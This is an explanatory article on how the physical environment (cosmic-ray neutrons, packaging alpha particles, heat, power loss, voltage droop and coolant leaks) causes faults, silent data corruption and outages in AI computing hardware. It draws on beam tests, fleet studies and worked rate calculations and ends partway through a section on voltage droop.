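# How the Physical Environment Can Disturb AI Systems, and How the Hazards Are Catalogued for Safety

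## How can the physical environment affect an AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computers that sit in buildings, draw electricity, give off heat and exchange signals over cables. A large language model, such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that memory chips store as small electric charges. Training is the calculation that sets these numbers, and it often takes weeks or months. Inference is the much shorter calculation that uses them to answer a user. An outside disturbance can stop either calculation, which people usually notice quickly. It can also introduce a wrong number without stopping the calculation, and people may never notice the error.

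### From the chip to the grid

The innermost layer is the accelerator, a chip that performs many multiplications in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). The accelerator's memory sits next to it and is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips. DRAM stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as charge on a tiny capacitor. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) put that charge at the level of femtocoulombs in *Cerberus*, a proposal for better memory protection. One femtocoulomb is about 6,000 electrons. They also point out that HBM routes each data channel through a single device, so one defective device can corrupt the whole channel. An ordinary server module spreads its data over several chips and can tolerate the loss of one.

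A circuit board joins the accelerator, the memory and the regulators that step down the supply voltage. Boards go into servers, servers into racks, and racks stand in rows in a hall. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the company's Fairwater data centre near Atlanta, where each rack holds up to 72 GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts. The building has two storeys to shorten the cables between racks. One liquid-cooling system serves the whole facility, a single network joins all the GPUs, and long-distance optical fibre links the site to another in Wisconsin. Nearly all the power that enters a rack leaves it as heat. Microsoft removes about 136 kilowatts from each rack of NVIDIA GB300 processors with a closed loop of treated water and glycol, and it runs leak-detection cables along every tray.

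An AI cluster depends on the electricity grid outside its site and may not have the backups of an ordinary data centre. Data centres traditionally protect against grid failure with batteries (an uninterruptible power supply), on-site generators, and two power cords per machine fed from separate lines. Microsoft left out all three for its GPU fleet in Atlanta and relied on a grid connection that it rates as capable of 99.99% availability, which still allows about 53 minutes without power a year.

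A robot or a self-driving car has a small version of the inner layers, plus sensors such as cameras and radar. An engineer can seal a memory chip away from rain and glare, but a camera has to be exposed to them to work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a safety mechanism that checks an AI driver often needs its own AI to perceive other vehicles. If the two share a camera, one patch of glare can cause errors in both.

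### The steps of a physical pathway

A physical pathway is the chain from something outside the computing system to a consequence inside it. It begins at a source, such as a lightning strike or a failed transformer. The disturbance travels through a medium (air, rock, coolant, a power cable) until it reaches an entry element, the component through which it first acts on the system. This can be a memory cell, power supply, cooling loop, network cable or sensor. The disturbance causes a fault there, which may produce an error, and the error may lead to a failure that users see.

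An outage at OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT, followed this chain. The source was a power failure on 26 December 2024 in a data centre belonging to one of OpenAI's cloud providers. The medium was the building's electrical supply, and the entry elements were the power inputs of the machines there, some of which ran OpenAI's databases. The fault was the machines' loss of power, the error was that databases could not respond, and the failure was that more than 90% of requests to ChatGPT and several other products returned errors. OpenAI kept copies of its databases around the world, but switching a whole region over to them required manual work by the cloud provider. Most services came back after four and a half hours and ChatGPT after more than seven and a half. One service, the text completions interface, kept working throughout.

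An entry element is similar to a port in electrical standards. Electropedia's *port* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, covers any interface through which the electromagnetic environment influences equipment. The equipment's case counts as a port because radio waves and static discharges can act through it. An entry element is broader only in that it also admits heat, water, vibration and other physical influences.

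Where an environmental disturbance enters an AI system depends on where one draws the system's boundary. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which supplied much of the field's vocabulary, counts power sources, cooling air and communication links as part of a computer's environment, along with the weather and the sky. Natural disturbances can therefore penetrate the hardware directly, as radiation does, or arrive through a connection the machine needs, as a power surge does. The paper argues that in both cases, a disturbance usually does harm only if the system already has a weakness, such as missing shielding.

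### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures because each offers a different chance to intervene. A fault is a physical defect or disturbance, such as a cracked solder joint or a burst of stray charge. An error is the wrong value or state that the fault produces. A failure is incorrect service delivered to the user.

Many errors never become failures. Avižienis and colleagues give three reasons: redundant parts may mask the error, the program may overwrite the wrong value before using it, or the program may never need that value. The chain also repeats at every layer, because a component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it. For example, a grid operator's failure is a fault for a data centre, and the data centre's failure is a fault for the company that rents its machines.

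Bloomfield and Rushby apply this vocabulary to AI with a model of four states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. Fault tolerance means returning from the error state to OK before anyone is harmed. If that does not work, the designer can still try to make the failure safe, as when a broken train stops instead of crashing. Bloomfield and Rushby think that fault avoidance, which means never leaving the OK state, cannot be the main strategy for AI components, because nobody understands well enough how they work internally. But fault tolerance depends on recognising the error state. This is easy when a server loses power but much harder with a language model, which gives some wrong answers even when its hardware is healthy.

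### Soft or permanent, reported or silent

A soft error is a wrong stored or computed value that leaves the hardware undamaged. Once the machine writes the right value back, the memory cell works as before. Particle strikes are the best-known cause. Permanent damage, such as a burnt-out regulator or a transistor with a broken insulating layer, persists until somebody replaces or bypasses the part. Between the two lie intermittent faults, which come and go. Venkatesha and Parthasarathi (2022), in *A Survey of fault models and fault tolerance methods*, trace these mostly to wear and manufacturing variation, and add that environmental conditions can switch them on and off. A worn circuit may compute correctly in the morning and wrongly when the hall warms up. (Usage varies: their survey treats "soft error" as another name for a transient fault, while Avižienis and colleagues apply it to the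 errors that intermittent faults produce.)

Engineers measure the rate of such faults in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. Even tiny rates add up across many bits. In an example from Venkatesha and Parthasarathi, each bit of a one-megabyte cache fails at a rate of 0.001 FIT. The cache has about 8.4 million bits, so its rate is 8,389 FIT, or one failure in roughly thirteen and a half years. A thousand such caches would together have one failure about every five days.

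How long a hardware fault lasts does not determine whether it is detected. Meta (2025), which runs one of the larger fleets of AI hardware, sorts its hardware errors into static ones (a device does not power on), transient ones (a device crashes under some loads or temperatures) and silent ones (silent data corruption, a wrong result that no hardware or software check reports). Silent errors can come from permanent faults. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of language-model training, deals specifically with permanent GPU defects that disturb the calculation without triggering an alarm. A chip with a permanent defect can give wrong results only for certain inputs, without any of those errors being reported.

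Meta puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical figure of one per million for bits flipped by soft errors. The company gives no time period for either figure, so they are better read as a comparison than as rates. It attributes the silent errors largely to defects in the silicon, so a silent error is weak evidence of an outside disturbance. The environment still matters, because Meta finds that voltage and temperature, along with age, affect whether these defects cause errors. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) similarly reports that, on the ground, silent corruption from short-lived outside causes such as radiation is comparatively rare, and that heat and heavy workloads make internal defects more likely to cause errors.

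### What an error-correcting code can repair

Hardware designers protect memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let the hardware detect and repair a limited number of wrong bits. The most common code for main memory corrects single errors and detects double errors, and typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. On each read, the memory controller recomputes the checks and finds any mismatches. A single flipped bit produces a pattern of mismatches unique to that bit, so the controller flips it back. Two flips produce a pattern that matches no single bit, so the controller can report the error but cannot repair it. Three flips can produce the same pattern as a single flip in some other bit, in which case the controller flips that correct bit and adds a fourth error. Four flips can produce no mismatches, so the controller doesn't detect the error.

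That was good enough while most memory errors were isolated soft errors. Kim and colleagues report that modern DRAM increasingly produces clusters of wrong bits, often up to 16 in a single read, because neighbouring cells share driver circuits. Adding a second code inside the memory chip can make errors harder to detect. They cite earlier work on a two-layer arrangement in which the inner code turned about 45% of double errors into triple ones, and the outer code then miscorrected about 55% of those. As a result, roughly a quarter of double errors went undetected, though the outer code alone would have reported them. For this reason, the DDR5 memory standard now limits how far an inner miscorrection can spread.

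Another limit of ECC, as Altenbernd and colleagues point out, is that it protects only stored data, so it does nothing about errors made during computation or on an unprotected link. They also call it ineffective against three or more flips, which slightly overstates the problem, because the controller catches some of those patterns. When correction fails, the hardware can still limit the damage. Documentation from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI accelerators, lists row remapping and error containment for its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Containment spares the applications that the bad memory did not touch.

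### Two meanings of coupling

Engineers use the word "coupling" in two senses. One of them, physical coupling, is how strongly a disturbance can pass from its source into a component. Missouri S&T's *The Three Elements of an EMC Problem*, a primer on electromagnetic compatibility (keeping electrical devices from interfering with one another), divides every such problem into a source, a path and a receptor. Energy can cross the path as a current in a conductor, through a magnetic field, through an electric field, or as radio waves. In one of the primer's cases, investigators traced malfunctioning turbine control valves at a nuclear power plant to the staff's walkie-talkies. The plant could remove the source by banning the radios near the equipment. If the radio waves had been inducing currents in a control cable, engineers could instead have weakened the coupling by shielding or filtering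 the cable.

Finding the path a disturbance takes is often difficult. In another of the primer's cases, investigators suspected that surges on a tramway's power line had disrupted its speed controller, but they could never reproduce the fault, so they redesigned the controller to ignore such inputs. A measure against one path may also strengthen another, according to the primer.

A coupling factor, unlike physical coupling, is a property that several components share, such as location, design or maintenance, and that exposes them all to the same cause. Nothing has to pass from one component to another. Two servers on the same shelf have a coupling factor even if no wire joins them, because one burst pipe will soak both. Avižienis and colleagues observe that running the same calculation on identical machines protects against physical faults on the assumption that the machines fail independently,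 and a coupling factor undermines that assumption. The result can be a common-cause failure, the loss of two or more components from one shared cause. Moving a backup server to another building removes a coupling factor, but reducing physical coupling takes a different measure, such as shielding a cable.

### A small example cluster

A hypothetical cluster illustrates these distinctions. It trains one language model on 32 GPUs, housed in three racks in one hall. The GPUs form four groups of eight, and each group holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica. At every step, each replica processes a different portion of the training text and calculates gradients, which indicate how to change the model's parameters. The replicas then average their gradients, and all four apply the same average. Once an hour the job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters from which training can restart.

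| Part | Location | Power | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas 1 and 2 | Rack 1 | Feed A | Liquid loop |
| Replica 3 | Rack 2 | Feed A | Liquid loop |
| Replica 4 and checkpoint storage | Rack 3 | Feed B | Liquid loop |
| Monitoring computer | Separate cabinet, same hall | Feed B | Room air |

Both power feeds come from the same substation outside the building. The monitoring computer reads temperatures, hardware error reports and the training loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts its text). It can halt the job but takes no part in training.

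A coolant leak inside rack 1 could damage replicas 1 and 2 together and may leave the others unharmed. If feed A fails, replicas 1, 2 and 3 all lose power, although replica 3 is in a different rack. If the cooling loop's pump stops, all four replicas overheat, but the monitoring computer stays up and can shut them down in order. Error-correcting code will probably stop a flipped bit in replica 2's memory from having any further effect. If the bit flips in one of replica 2's arithmetic units, which the code doesn't protect, the wrong gradient enters the average, and one step later all four replicas have slightly wrong parameters, regardless of their rack or power feed. The monitoring computer receives no error report, so it can't respond unless the loss changes visibly.

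## Which particles from space can flip a bit, and can neutrinos?

Fast neutrons are the main particles from space that flip bits at ground level. They carry no charge, so they pass easily through air, roofs and server cases, and a few hit an atomic nucleus inside a chip. Neutrinos cause a negligible share of computing errors. They are also uncharged and are vastly more numerous than fast neutrons, but they interact very rarely and usually leave very little energy behind when they do.

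### From a cosmic ray to a changed bit

A cosmic ray is a proton or a heavier nucleus that arrives from space at close to the speed of light. Most come from supernovae and other violent events in the galaxy, and a few from the Sun. When one hits the atmosphere, it shatters the nucleus of an air atom, and the fragments shatter other nuclei, producing a shower of up to billions of particles. In *Ask an Expert*, two physicists at Los Alamos National Laboratory told Laird (2026) that the air absorbs many of the charged particles in the shower, while neutrons travel on to the ground.

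A neutron has to hit a nucleus before it can free any charge in a chip. *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits*, a lecture by the retired IBM engineer Rauch, describes two possible results. The neutron may knock a silicon nucleus out of place and send it through a few micrometres of the chip. More damagingly, it may break the nucleus apart (spallation). In Rauch's example, the silicon nucleus emits two protons and two neutrons and becomes an unstable magnesium nucleus, which then splits into carbon, a neutron and three alpha particles (helium nuclei).

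The charged fragments knock electrons loose along their tracks, freeing about 44 femtocoulombs of charge for each million electronvolts (MeV) of energy they lose. Some of this charge recombines or drifts away. The electric field around a nearby transistor collects the rest, and the track can distort that field so that it reaches deeper into the silicon and collects more. If the collected charge exceeds the critical charge, the smallest amount that changes the state of a memory cell or circuit node, a stored 1 becomes a 0 or the reverse. This is called a single-event upset, a soft error caused by one particle strike.

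*First Record of Single Event Upset on the Ground* (Normand, Wert and colleagues, 2010) reports that memory chips IBM tested between 1978 and 1986 had critical charges of 200 to 240 femtocoulombs. Freeing that much charge takes about 5 MeV deposited in the right spot. Cells have since shrunk, so they need less charge to flip, but they also collect charge from a smaller volume. In DRAM, the smaller volume mattered much more. Ziegler, in *Trends in Electronic Reliability*, estimates that DRAM's cosmic-ray error rate per bit fell by about six orders of magnitude over 15 years.

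The error rate per bit in static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside processors, fell only about tenfold between 1984 and 2000. Over the same period, the number of bits per chip grew about a thousandfold, so the error rate per chip rose. Stephen Wender, one of the physicists Laird interviewed, thinks the rate per bit is now increasing again in chips with features below 5 nanometres.

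### Neutrons, protons, muons and alpha particles

The number of particles that arrive is a poor predictor of how many errors they cause. The table gives rough figures for sea level.

| Particle | Arrivals per cm² per hour | How it frees charge | Effect on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast neutron (above 10 MeV) | 13 | Breaks or displaces a nucleus | Main cause from space |
| Proton | Under 0.5 | Much as a neutron does, at high energy | Small, because protons are few |
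| Muon | 60 | Directly, in a very thin track | Rarely enough charge |
| Alpha particle from ceramic packaging | 0.02 to 0.05 | Directly, in a dense track | Can exceed that of neutrons |
| Solar neutrino | 230 trillion | Almost never interacts | Negligible |

Muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron, outnumber fast neutrons, but each frees only about a hundredth of a femtocoulomb of charge per micrometre of silicon. An alpha particle from a radioactive impurity stops within 20 to 50 micrometres, and Rauch's figures imply that it frees about 9 femtocoulombs per micrometre. A small number of alphas can therefore cause many errors. In one of Rauch's projections, about 13,000 fast neutrons cross each square centimetre of an SRAM chip in a thousand hours and cause 300 FIT per megabit. The ceramic package emits only 30 alpha particles over the same area and time, but they cause 1,200 FIT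 per megabit.

Alpha particles from chip packaging, rather than particles from space, caused the first soft errors that anyone explained in computers on the ground. (Engineers at Hughes Aircraft had attributed upsets in satellites to cosmic rays in 1975.) In 1978, May and Woods of Intel traced random failures in a memory chip to uranium and thorium in its ceramic lid. The ceramic plant had been using water contaminated by uranium mine tailings upstream. Chip makers can now buy purer materials, but these cost more.

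Slow neutrons, which have lost nearly all their energy in concrete, water or other surroundings, can also cause upsets if the chip contains boron-10. A boron-10 nucleus captures the neutron and splits into lithium and an alpha particle. Rauch reports that, in a beam of slow neutrons, SRAM without a boron-containing glass had an error rate about 1,500 times lower than SRAM with it. Manufacturers have removed most of the boron-10, but apparently not all of it. In *Cosmic challenge*, Brazil (2021) describes tests by the physicist Christopher Frost and the computer scientist Paolo Rech in which slow neutrons affected all six commercial devices tested.

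### The rate formula and the Cray-1

The expected number of upsets per hour is a product of three numbers:

$$R = \Phi \times \sigma \times N$$

Here Φ is the flux (particles per square centimetre per hour), σ is the upset cross-section of one bit, and N is the number of bits. The cross-section is the area of an imaginary target on which every hit would cause an upset. It is much smaller than the memory cell because most neutrons pass through without hitting a nucleus. Multiplying R by a billion gives the rate in FIT.

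The oldest record anyone has applied the formula to dates from 1976, when Cray lent its first Cray-1 supercomputer to Los Alamos for a six-month trial. The machine stored parity bits, which show that a bit in a group has changed but not which one. In 910 hours, its 75 million bits produced 152 parity errors, or about one every six hours. Because of its altitude, Los Alamos has a neutron flux of 84 per square centimetre per hour, about six times New York's. Normand and colleagues divided the errors by the flux, the bits and the hours, and got a cross-section of 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ cm² per bit. That corresponds to about 2.2 FIT per bit at Los Alamos.

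Nobody in 1976 knew what had caused the errors. More than 30 years later, Normand and colleagues attributed them to neutrons because the errors were consistent with cross-sections measured on similar chips of that era, which were between about 1 and 8 × 10⁻¹¹ cm². A parity bit can't show why another bit changed, so the attribution depends on this match, which is good circumstantial evidence.

James Ziegler of IBM and William Lanford of Yale predicted such errors in 1979, before anyone had identified one on the ground. They took the sea-level flux of each kind of particle, estimated how often it would produce a burst of charge in silicon, and compared those bursts with what memory circuits could tolerate. According to O'Gorman, Ross and colleagues in *Field testing for cosmic ray soft errors in semiconductor memories*, the effect looked small for the 64-kilobit chips of the time.

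O'Gorman and colleagues then tested the prediction at IBM. They ran 864 four-megabit DRAM chips near sea level for 4.0 million chip-hours and recorded 24 errors. They then ran the same chips in a vault under 20 metres of rock for 5.1 million chip-hours and recorded none. Alpha particles from the packaging would have kept causing errors in the vault, so nearly all of the 24 errors must have come from cosmic rays.

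Evidence from more recent machines is weaker. Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues (2024), in *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays*, compared the logs of two computer clusters in Barcelona with hourly counts from a neutron monitor in Guadalajara, and found no sign that memory errors rose and fell with the neutrons. One of the clusters, the MareNostrum 3 supercomputer, had logged 4.5 million corrected and 71 uncorrected memory errors in about two years. According to Ziegler, the neutron flux at a fixed site varies by at most 30% over a solar cycle, so this test could miss a small contribution from neutrons, though it would be less likely to miss a large one. The null result also fits the steep fall in DRAM's sensitivity.

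### What neutron beams show about AI chips

At natural flux, a single chip may go centuries without an upset. Engineers therefore test chips in a beam of neutrons whose range of energies is similar to that of neutrons at ground level. According to Laird's interviewees, an hour in the beam at Los Alamos equals about 100 years of natural exposure. The beam at ChipIR, a British facility, is far more intense, at roughly a billion times the natural flux.

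*Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes Under Neutron Beam* (Gupta, Lo and Callegari, 2024) describes how NVIDIA tests chips in the beam. Engineers write a known pattern into a test chip, leave it in the beam for five minutes, then read it back and count the flipped bits. They repeat this for other patterns and voltages. They divide the number of flipped bits by the number of neutrons per square centimetre to get the cross-section, then multiply that by New York's flux of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour to get the natural rate.

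*Trikarenos* (2024) reports a neutron test of an experimental processor with 28-nanometre features. At ChipIR, the processor received 6.88 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre, as many as New York would receive in six million years. Its memory had 18,786 errors, which works out to a cross-section of 1.08 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit. At New York's rate of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, that is about 140 FIT (errors per billion hours) per megabit. Each bit is about 2,400 times less sensitive than a bit in the Cray-1.

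Beam tests have their own problems. ISIS's *NVIDIA uses ChipIr to reduce errors in GPU systems* (2022) reports that the beam damaged some GPU memory, causing intermittent errors that the engineers had to separate from soft errors. When Gupta and colleagues weakened the beam tenfold, they also got much higher FIT rates than they expected, which they list as an open issue.

The most informative recent result for large AI chips comes from *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025). The Google team put a Trillium TPU, one of the company's AI accelerators, in a beam of 67 MeV protons while it ran AI workloads. The test was meant for satellites, but the measured cross-sections can also be used for chips on the ground, because protons above about 30 MeV upset chips almost exactly as neutrons do.

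The logic and on-chip SRAM were the most sensitive parts. They mainly produced silent data corruption, with a cross-section of 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² per chip. At New York's neutron flux, one chip would have a silent error about every 1,000 to 1,500 years, and a fleet of 100,000 chips would have one every four or five days. These rates are rough because many natural neutrons have energies far above 67 MeV.

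The chip's high-bandwidth memory had a cross-section of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ cm² per chip for errors that its error-correcting code detected but could not repair. Google could not count the errors the code repaired, because the memory reports them only above a vendor-set threshold. The main vulnerability in this test was therefore the computing circuitry, which memory codes do not protect.

In *Evaluation of Single Event Effect on RK3588 Neural Processing Unit*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found far more errors in a much smaller AI chip. They counted 14,018 after 8.25 × 10⁹ neutrons per square centimetre, which would be about one error every five years at New York's flux. But 99.97% of these were changes in recognition accuracy or processing time, some of them improvements. Brazil reports Frost and Rech's earlier estimate of one error every 3.2 years for an average GPU. Both rates are more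 than a hundred times Google's, probably in large part because the teams counted different things as errors, so none of these figures is a general failure rate for AI hardware.

Short tests can also miss rare events. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) exposed a small image-recognition network to neutrons at ChipIR. Its accuracy held steady in runs of about 20 minutes but fell abruptly in two of six runs that lasted about four hours.

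### Can a neutrino flip a bit?

Cray-History.net, a website about Cray computers, introduces the Cray-1 record with a link to a write-up that it describes as following "the track of the neutrinos" through the failed bits. The abstract printed beneath attributes the errors to atmospheric neutrons. The names are easy to confuse and both particles are uncharged, but of the two, only neutrons interact through the strong force, which holds nuclei together. As a result, a silicon nucleus is more than a billion billion times as big a target for a fast neutron as for a typical solar neutrino.

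Neutrinos come from many places. *Grand Unified Neutrino Spectrum at Earth* (2019) reviews sources that include the Sun, the Earth's interior, the atmosphere and the Big Bang. Neutrinos left over from the Big Bang have far too little energy to free even one electron in silicon. Those from the Sun and the atmosphere need a calculation, which has the same form as the upset formula:

$$\text{interactions per second} = \text{flux} \times \text{cross-section} \times \text{target nuclei}$$

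A cubic centimetre of silicon, which is more than a large GPU's main chip contains, has 5 × 10²² nuclei. The standard figure for the solar neutrino flux is 6.5 × 10¹⁰ per square centimetre per second, and a solar neutrino's average cross-section for bouncing off a silicon nucleus is about 10⁻⁴³ cm². Multiplying these three numbers gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ interactions per second, or one per century. The flux of fast neutrons is only 0.0036 per square centimetre per second, but their cross-section for breaking a silicon nucleus is about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ cm², which gives one reaction every three hours. The same method, with other standard cross-sections, gives the remaining rows of this table.

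| Event in 1 cm³ of silicon | How often | Energy released | Charge freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast neutron breaks a nucleus | Every 3 hours | Several MeV or more | Hundreds of femtocoulombs |
| Solar neutrino bounces off a nucleus | Once a century | Usually a few eV, at most about 17 keV | Under 1 femtocoulomb |
| Solar neutrino hits an electron | Once in several hundred years | Usually up to several hundred keV | Up to about 30 femtocoulombs, thinly spread |
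| Atmospheric neutrino breaks a nucleus | Once in about 2 million years | Several MeV or more | Hundreds of femtocoulombs |

A neutrino that bounces off a nucleus gives it very little energy, at most about 2E²/Mc², where E is the neutrino's energy and Mc², the energy equivalent of the nucleus's mass, is about 26,000 MeV. Most solar neutrinos have less than 0.42 MeV, so the recoil has at most 14 electronvolts. About one solar neutrino in ten thousand comes from a reaction that can give it up to 15 MeV, enough for a recoil of up to 17 keV. Even if all of that energy freed charge, it would free only about 0.8 femtocoulombs, enough to flip only the most sensitive circuits.

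Scattering off electrons is a more serious candidate, because an electron is light and can carry away much of the neutrino's energy. The total charge it frees can exceed the critical charge of a modern cell, but that charge is spread over hundreds of micrometres or more, so any one cell collects very little. Rauch gives the same reason why beta particles, which are electrons from radioactive decay, do not cause upsets. If tracks with charge this sparse could flip bits, muons would already be flipping them, since muons leave similar tracks hundreds of millions of times as often.

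That leaves atmospheric neutrinos, which come from cosmic-ray showers and can have enough energy to break a nucleus as a neutron does. At sea level, neutrons would cause up to 1,000 silent errors a year in a million chips like Google's. Atmospheric neutrinos break nuclei about six billion times less often, so if each reaction is as harmful as a neutron's, they would cause one silent error in the same million chips every several million years.

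IBM's underground test gives a separate limit that is much looser than the calculated one but needs no neutrino theory. Twenty metres of rock stop cosmic-ray neutrons and leave neutrinos practically unaffected. O'Gorman and colleagues saw no errors in the vault, so they could put the rate there below 450 FIT per chip with 90% confidence, compared with 5,950 FIT above ground. Neutrinos, alpha particles and everything else that persisted in the vault therefore caused less than about 8% of the errors above ground.

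### One strike, several bits

A single strike can flip more than one bit. A fragment that travels sideways may cross several neighbouring cells, or several fragments from one nucleus may each hit a different cell. Rauch says that in one common type of chip, a single fragment crosses several cells in up to 10% of upsets, while several fragments hit different cells in less than 1%, though these can flip bits that lie further apart. In an IBM test high in the Rocky Mountains, O'Gorman and colleagues saw up to five wrong bits from one event. They also found that multiple errors were more than twice as common when cosmic rays dominated as when alpha particles did.

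The usual error-correcting code can repair only one wrong bit per word, so designers assign neighbouring cells to different words, which is called interleaving. A strike across three cells then leaves one wrong bit in each of three words, and the code can repair them all. In *Trikarenos*, all 18,786 memory errors were single wrong bits that the hardware corrected.

Interleaving does not help with logic circuits, where a strike on a gate can send a brief pulse down the wires and several registers (small stores for values in use) may capture it. In *Neutron induced strike*, Rao and Desai (2016) simulated strikes on small benchmark circuits. Up to 8% of the strikes that caused an error flipped several registers. The share was up to 50% when the particle hit a gate, compared with about 2% when it hit a register directly. Tougher registers would therefore prevent most errors, but many of the remaining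 errors would involve several bits. The circuits had 180- and 65-nanometre features, much larger than those in current AI chips, and Rao and Desai expect multiple flips to become more likely as features shrink.

But multiple wrong bits don't prove a particle strike. Brazil describes a year-long search on about 1,000 computer nodes without error correction, in which Leonardo Bautista-Gomez and Simon McIntosh-Smith found several errors with too many wrong bits for ordinary codes to catch. Boixaderas and colleagues later included data from this search in their study and found no consistent link between its errors and the neutron counts.

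### What a solar particle storm adds

An active Sun usually reduces the radiation at ground level, because the solar wind deflects cosmic rays coming from the rest of the galaxy. In rare solar particle storms, however, the Sun accelerates protons to energies high enough to start their own showers. Neutron monitors detect the extra particles, typically for a few hours at most. In the strongest event on record, in February 1956, count rates at some stations briefly rose to tens of times their usual level.

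An hour at 50 times the normal flux adds as much exposure as 49 ordinary hours. For 100,000 chips like Google's, that means about half an extra silent error on average. This estimate is rough because neutrons from solar storms tend to have lower energies than those from galactic cosmic rays. The larger danger to a data centre on the ground may be the currents that some solar storms induce in power grids.

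Aircraft are more exposed because they fly above most of the atmosphere. In November 2025, airlines grounded thousands of planes for a software update after one had suddenly lost altitude in October. Laird reports that the concern was solar radiation affecting the flight-control computers. As Wender understands it, some planes had received new software that did not compensate well enough for upsets in the chips.

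## How do heat, power disturbances, radio noise and vibration cause computing errors?

Heat, low voltage and electrical noise mostly cause errors by reducing the safety margins in a machine's timing, stored charge and supply voltage. A chip without defects has enough margin for ordinary conditions, and under worse ones its protective circuits often slow it down or switch it off before it makes an error. A chip with a manufacturing defect may have almost no margin, so a small change in temperature or voltage can cause an error.

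| Influence | Entry element | Typical fault | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Logic circuits, memory cells | Late signals, leaking charge, faster wear | Cooling, refresh, throttling |
| Voltage droop | Power wiring on the chip | Late signals | Capacitors, extra voltage |
| Dip in the grid supply | Power supply unit | Loss of power | Batteries, generators |
| Lightning, static discharge | Cables, exposed contacts | Burnt-out parts, stray pulses | Surge arresters, clamping diodes |
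| Geomagnetic storm | Power input, through the grid | Loss of power | Grid protection, backup power |
| Radio noise | Cables, circuit-board traces | Stray voltages on signal lines | Shielding, filtering, grounding |
| Vibration, loud sound | Hard disks, connectors | Misplaced read head, broken contact | Damping, solid-state drives |
| Moisture, dust, corrosive gas | Boards, connectors, fibre ends | Short circuits, poor contacts, dim light signals | Filtered air, humidity control |

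### Heat

A processor moves data between registers in step with a clock. At 2 gigahertz, each step lasts 500 picoseconds. If the slowest signal needs 450 picoseconds, the margin is 50. Heat raises the resistance of the wires and changes the speed of the transistors, and a signal that needs 510 picoseconds arrives too late for the register to store it correctly. (At the low voltages of current chips, some transistors are slower when cold, so designers check both extremes.)

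Meta found that temperature and voltage also affect whether a defective chip gives wrong results. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one in a thousand chips at Google has such defects, similar to Meta's figure, and that a defective chip may fail on one run of a program and pass on the next. Google returned a selection of suspect chips to their makers, who could not reproduce the errors in 36% of them.

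The median defective AI accelerator in Google's checks produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or one about every 45 days. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, 100 such chips would together produce roughly two wrong outputs a day. The proton-beam results in the previous section imply that neutrons would cause one silent error every four or five days in a fleet of that size. The comparison is rough because it applies the median rate to every defective chip and assumes that nobody has removed any of them.

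Heat affects memory differently, by shortening the time a DRAM cell can hold its data. The cell's charge leaks away within milliseconds to seconds, so the memory reads and rewrites every cell at regular intervals, a process called refresh. The time a cell can hold its data falls exponentially as temperature rises, according to *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017). For the older DDR3 memory, *Understanding and Improving the Latency of DRAM-Based Memory Systems* (2017) gives a standard refresh interval of 64 milliseconds, or 32 milliseconds above 85°C.

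These intervals leave a wide margin. Tests in *Reducing DRAM Latency at Low Cost by Exploiting Heterogeneity* (2016) found no errors at 85°C with intervals of up to 144 milliseconds, or at 55°C with intervals of up to 512 milliseconds. Some cells are harder to protect because their retention time changes unpredictably, and *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) notes that these cells are hard to identify in factory tests. Still, a survey of reproducible computing, *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), concludes that temperature has little effect on memory errors after accounting for other variables. One would expect this result if refresh and cooling work as intended.

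When a GPU gets too hot, it lowers its clock speed (throttling), which protects the calculation but slows it down. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) measured lasting temperature differences between front and rear GPUs in a cluster of NVIDIA H200s, and the hotter GPUs throttled more often. Training replicas must wait for each other at every step, so one hot GPU can delay the rest. Kurzynski (2025), in *Lit Silicon*, gained up to 6% in training speed on AMD machines by managing power to compensate for uneven temperatures. Even the daily cycle of outdoor temperature slightly changed the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training run.

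Heat also wears chips out. The usual estimate is the Arrhenius formula, which compares the rate of ageing at two absolute temperatures:

$$\text{acceleration} = \exp\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_1}-\frac{1}{T_2}\right)\right]$$

Here E is the energy barrier of the ageing process and k is Boltzmann's constant. With a typical barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 72°C ages about five times as fast as one at 50°C. *GreenDynaMix* (2026) found that a desktop GPU settled at 70 to 75°C when running language models and near 50°C when running a 3D game or detecting objects in images. From these temperatures, it estimates that language models age the GPU roughly four to six times as fast as other common uses. The study recorded temperatures for 160 seconds and calculated the ageing, so this rate of wear has not yet been observed in these GPUs.

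### Voltage droop and dips in the supply

The supply voltage inside a chip drops whenever the circuits suddenly draw more current. The size of this droop is approximately

$$\Delta V = IR + L\frac{dI}{dt}$$

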